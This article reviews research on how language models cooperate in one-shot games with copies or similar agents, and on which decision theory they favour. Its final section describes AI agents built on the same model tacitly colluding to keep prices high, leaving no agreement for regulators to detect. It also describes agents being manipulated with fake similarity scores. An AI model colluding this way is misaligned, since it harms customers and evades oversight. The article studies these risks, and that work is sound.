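If the models cooperate because they weigh the other player's likely response, changing the relative payoffs should change how much similarity they require. Kundu and colleagues first multiplied all the payoffs by 3 and then by 10, which should have no effect, and found no notable change. They then raised the benefit that each player's cooperation brings the other. In their theory, this lowers the required similarity from 50 percent to 20 percent in one version and 10 percent in another. In line with this, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at similarity scores between 10 and 30 percent. A general inclination to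 be kind to similar agents would not obviously produce this pattern.

More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the theory, which predicts a sudden switch at 50 percent. At low reasoning effort Gemini shifted gradually over several scores, while at high effort it switched very sharply.

Many of the models' written explanations include the calculation. At a score of 40 percent, Qwen reasoned that the other player had a 40 percent chance of copying its choice and would otherwise defect. On that assumption, cooperating was worth 0.8 points and defecting 1 point, so Qwen defected. It added that it would cooperate at scores above 50 percent.

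However, the models did not all interpret the percentage the same way. In one answer at a score of 80 percent, Claude Haiku took it as the chance that the other player would make the same choice rather than the opposite one. That made cooperating worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. On this interpretation, the threshold for cooperating is 75 percent rather than 50.

Kundu and colleagues had already rewritten the prompt to avoid such confusion. Their first version said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which models interpreted as a general resemblance, a correlation between answers, or a chance that both answers came from the same distribution. The final wording made clear that the similarity was in reasoning, but not what a given percentage implied about the other player's choice.

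Some models reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise. When GPT 5.4 mini was told that the other player was 100 percent similar, it answered that defecting was dominant for both, so both would defect. Binmore similarly argues that rational players will make the same choice, which is to defect.

This argument may also explain why Claude Haiku stopped cooperating at the highest scores. A score of 80 percent lends itself to a calculation with probabilities, while a score of 100 percent may suggest two perfect reasoners who both find the dominant act. Haiku did sometimes use the dominance argument at 80 percent too. If two instances of Haiku each cooperated 70 percent of the time, independently, they would make the same choice only 58 percent of the time, so the stated score of 80 percent would be wrong even for two copies of Haiku.

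The researchers had another model sort the explanations into 17 kinds of reason. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of explanations, while concern for the players' total payoff remained rare. The models therefore mostly presented cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. Their behaviour also changed when the payoffs changed, which supports these explanations, although a written explanation does not prove what produced a choice.

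### Signs of a response to wording

A model should make the same choice whether it is told that two agents are 80 percent similar or 20 percent different. When Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and changed the percentages to match, Gemini behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Gemma cooperated only when the stated difference was zero, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

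Adding a third player also made cooperation much rarer than the theory predicts. In the three-player public goods game, everyone should contribute once similarity exceeds 50 percent. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60 percent, but Claude Haiku never contributed. Gemma contributed only at 100 percent similarity, and neither Gemma nor DeepSeek contributed more than 42 percent of the time.

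Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity, there is only a one-in-four chance that both other players contribute. That would matter if contributing helped only when everyone did it. In this game each contribution helps on its own, so the models that held back at high similarity scores were giving up points by the theory's standard.

In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight on when told that the other driver was 0 percent similar. The models' explanation was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice. But 0 percent similarity could equally mean that the drivers choose independently. Two instances of Gemma given this prompt would both drive straight on and crash.

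Some models respond to the word "similar" rather than to evidence, and the clearest sign of this is their response to similarity scores based on random noise. Kundu and colleagues named ten possible sources for the score and encouraged the models to consider how relevant each was. Seven were published question sets on subjects from expert knowledge to everyday interests, and one was the prisoner's dilemma experiment itself. For the other two, a random process assigned each model a sequence of die rolls or coin tosses, and the score measured how well the two models' sequences matched.

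Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to scores from dice and coins much as they did with scores from the other sources. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these scores were meaningless, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. The researchers compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

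These models cooperated less readily when the score was low, so they don't seem to have been reasoning that the other player was probably a language model too and therefore likely to choose as they did. That reasoning would apply equally whatever the dice showed.

### Scores based on real answers

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four sets. On three of the sets, the models were 62 to 99 percent similar. They agreed much less on the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard academic questions.

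The researchers then gave the models these scores and had them play. Each player's payoff is 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The average payoff was 1.73 with scores from moral questions and 1.71 with scores from a personality test, but only 1.43 with scores from questions about Newcomb-like problems and 1.02 with scores from the exam. The similarity scores thus recovered at most about 72 percent of the gain from cooperation. In *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts between the players recovered 80 percent, trusted mediators about 70 percent and repeated play about 59 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

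These averages can hide exploitation. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0, which averages 1.5. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so a model that cooperated with it because their answers to a personality test agreed would have received nothing. The theory requires that one model would switch from defection to cooperation if the other did, and agreement on a personality test is weak evidence of that.

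The models were less cautious when they judged their similarity themselves. Each model read another's answers and explanations without seeing its own, then estimated how similar the two models were. Models rated one another as highly similar even on the exam, where their answers often differed. This mutual trust rested on weak evidence, but it raised the average payoff with scores from the exam from 1.02 to 1.62.

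### A copy or a stranger who thinks alike

A model that cooperates with its copy may be favouring its own kind rather than reasoning about the link between their choices. To separate these explanations, a test has to vary the other player's identity independently of how that player reasons.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven leading models across more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The researchers conclude that the models' apparent loyalty to themselves is an inference that both players follow a similar policy. Both EDT and FDT would predict this, since a shared name or maker doesn't matter in itself in either theory.

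Other results from Za and colleagues make it harder to describe language models as following one theory. The same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families. Still, after observing a model in five to ten scenarios, the researchers could account for about half of the variation in its choices in new ones.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a public goods game with many rounds. They told models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing a model with their own name, and this difference alone changed how much the models contributed. In one version, each model played three other instances of itself.

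Kim (2025) tested 28 models in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Across 4,200 trials, Kim told the models that their opponents were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you", and 21 of the 28 reasoned differently depending on the opponent. Kim treats this as a measure of self-awareness. It is at least evidence that models respond to a description of the other player, but a model might change its guess because it expects an AI to be better at the game, without considering whether its choice is linked to its opponent's.

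### Working out similarity from past play

Agents outside an experiment will rarely receive a trustworthy similarity score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that infer the similarity themselves. They report that when agents built on large AI models plan optimally, they consistently reach stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They explain this using the concepts of embedded agents and embedded equilibrium from their earlier theory.

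According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in these experiments see a complete record of past play before they make their final decision. The record shows either their games with each other or how each of them played against the same scripted opponents. Cooperation after seeing the second kind of record is better evidence for the theory, because agents that have never played each other can't be repaying past kindness.

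These results are consistent with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in single-round games, because the agents in those games had no comparable record and did not go through the same planning. Meulemans and colleagues show what agents can do when they have evidence of similarity and a procedure for using it, rather than what a model does when someone only describes a dilemma to it.

### Matching and differing without messages

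In most of these experiments, the models only had to decide whether to trust that they and their copies would act alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested games in which copies had to act differently. They ran about 53,000 one-round games between copies of 13 models. The copies could not communicate. The researchers told each copy that the other players were running the same model, but instructed it to maximise its own reward. They rotated the names of the actions so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

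Each result received a score from −1 (the worst possible joint result) to 1 (the best). A score of 0 means that the copies did as well as they would in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two copies that each cooperated half the time would score 0.5.

The two strongest models did well in two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the game where two people want to meet but prefer different places.

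The other 11 models were smaller and had publicly available weights. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and some scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games where both players gain from joint effort. Their scores were much worse when the copies had to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5. In a game with two actions that rewards the players only if their choices differ, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differed a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

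Dai's two labelled copies need only their labels and a shared rule to choose different letters, so it matters whether each instance knew which player it was. Sinishaw and colleagues ran the instances "as Players 1 and 2", but they also write that the models had no player number to break the tie. They do not print the prompt.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the copies had to choose different actions, which suggests that at least some instances could tell their roles apart. Two instances that follow the same strategy with separate random draws can do little better in such a game than picking an action at random, which scores about 0. So the prompts probably contained some difference, such as a player number or a position in the payoff table, and GPT-5.6 Luna used it. If the smaller models received the same information, they failed to use it. The high scores therefore don't show that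 reasoning alone can make identical copies choose differently.

The prisoner's dilemma scores are also hard to interpret because Sinishaw and colleagues compared the models' play with an equilibrium, not with the same models' play when they didn't know they faced a copy. Some smaller models may cooperate with anyone, as GPT-4o often does. The effect of similarity is much clearer in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, who did make that comparison.

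The models did worse in larger groups. The 11 smaller models played in two teams of two or three agents each, and the two stronger models were left out because of the cost. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still beat the equilibrium in most types of game. With three actions, almost every model fell below it in almost every type. The exception was a game in which both teams win if enough members of each choose the right action, where the same two models scored 0.21 and 0.24.

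### Which theory models say they prefer

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. The research group Epoch AI describes 407 of them as capability questions, which have correct answers. An example is a question about what a given theory recommends. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

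More capable models tend to favour EDT on the attitude questions. Oesterheld and others first found this trend, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found it again in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

"Favour EDT" is a loose description, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. After excluding some unsuitable ones, Cooper counted 17, and the two theories agree on 13 of them. In one of these, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up smoking because of a gene that causes both smoking and disease. Cooper says that both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking in that case.

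The unsuitable questions measured something other than the model's preferred theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that reasons causally. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as agreeing with CDT. But someone who prefers EDT could easily think the assistant has no such duty. Cooper notes that these questions probably make the model's agreement with EDT look lower than it is.

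Later models often name functional decision theory (FDT) when asked which theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on LessWrong. An informal survey, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that the major models all favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Most decision theorists, by contrast, favour taking both boxes. One possible explanation, suggested in the informal survey, is that the models have absorbed the views of people who write about decision theory online, such as members of LessWrong. But that would not by itself explain why more capable models favour EDT more strongly, unless they are also better at absorbing those views or at guessing which answer people want.

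### Arguments learned from text

Kimi K2.6's reasoning in the same research note shows how hard it is to tell calculation from memory. Kimi played a dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Cooperating meant losing 1 point and giving the other instance 2.

Kimi's answer began with the conclusion that it should defect because defecting was dominant. It then brought up superrationality and Hofstadter, switched between the options several times, and ended with cooperation. It also included the remark that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". The answer therefore combined reasoning about the link between the choices with a known argument and a guess about the prompt's purpose.

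A model, like a person, can learn an argument from a text and still reason with it. A better test of its reasoning is whether it applies the argument correctly to cases it has not seen. Gemini did well on this test when the payoffs changed, but badly when the score came from dice.

The researchers also showed that training can change which argument a model follows. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. For each prompt, they collected 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

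Pairing each of the 16 answers with the other 15 rewards defection, even though every answer comes from the same model. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07 points, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. The model learns to defect, although two copies get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

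After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed the other way. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in the twins' dilemma was irrational, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards.

The trained model's answers still depended on wording. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twins' dilemma, the model answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it back to the arguments for cooperating. A model's answer to one question about decision theory therefore does not reliably predict what it will do, or even what it will say when someone phrases the question differently.

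The researchers chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on the twins' dilemma itself. They suspect that more ordinary multi-agent training could push models in the same direction, though more weakly, and that developers could probably reverse the shift with further training.

### When cooperation is collusion

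Two agents may cooperate at someone else's expense. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users or other people.

One example is their version of the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each set a price between 2 and 5, and the cheaper seller takes customers from the other. Under standard theory, the sellers will undercut each other until both charge 2. If they cooperate, both charge 5, which is good for the sellers and bad for their customers. Gemini tended to keep its price high when the stated similarity was high, just as it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

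If two shops used the same model to set their prices, the agents could keep prices high in this way without exchanging a message. They would only need to believe that they reason alike, so there would be no agreement for a regulator to find. Such pairs may be common, since many people choose from the same few models. The belief could also be false. As Kundu and colleagues note, someone could invent a similarity score to manipulate an agent, and the models that cooperated because of dice and coins would be easy to fool.

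Training agents to reason causally might prevent this kind of collusion, and copies that share a goal would still cooperate. But copies working for different people could no longer rely on their similarity to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone, including those people.
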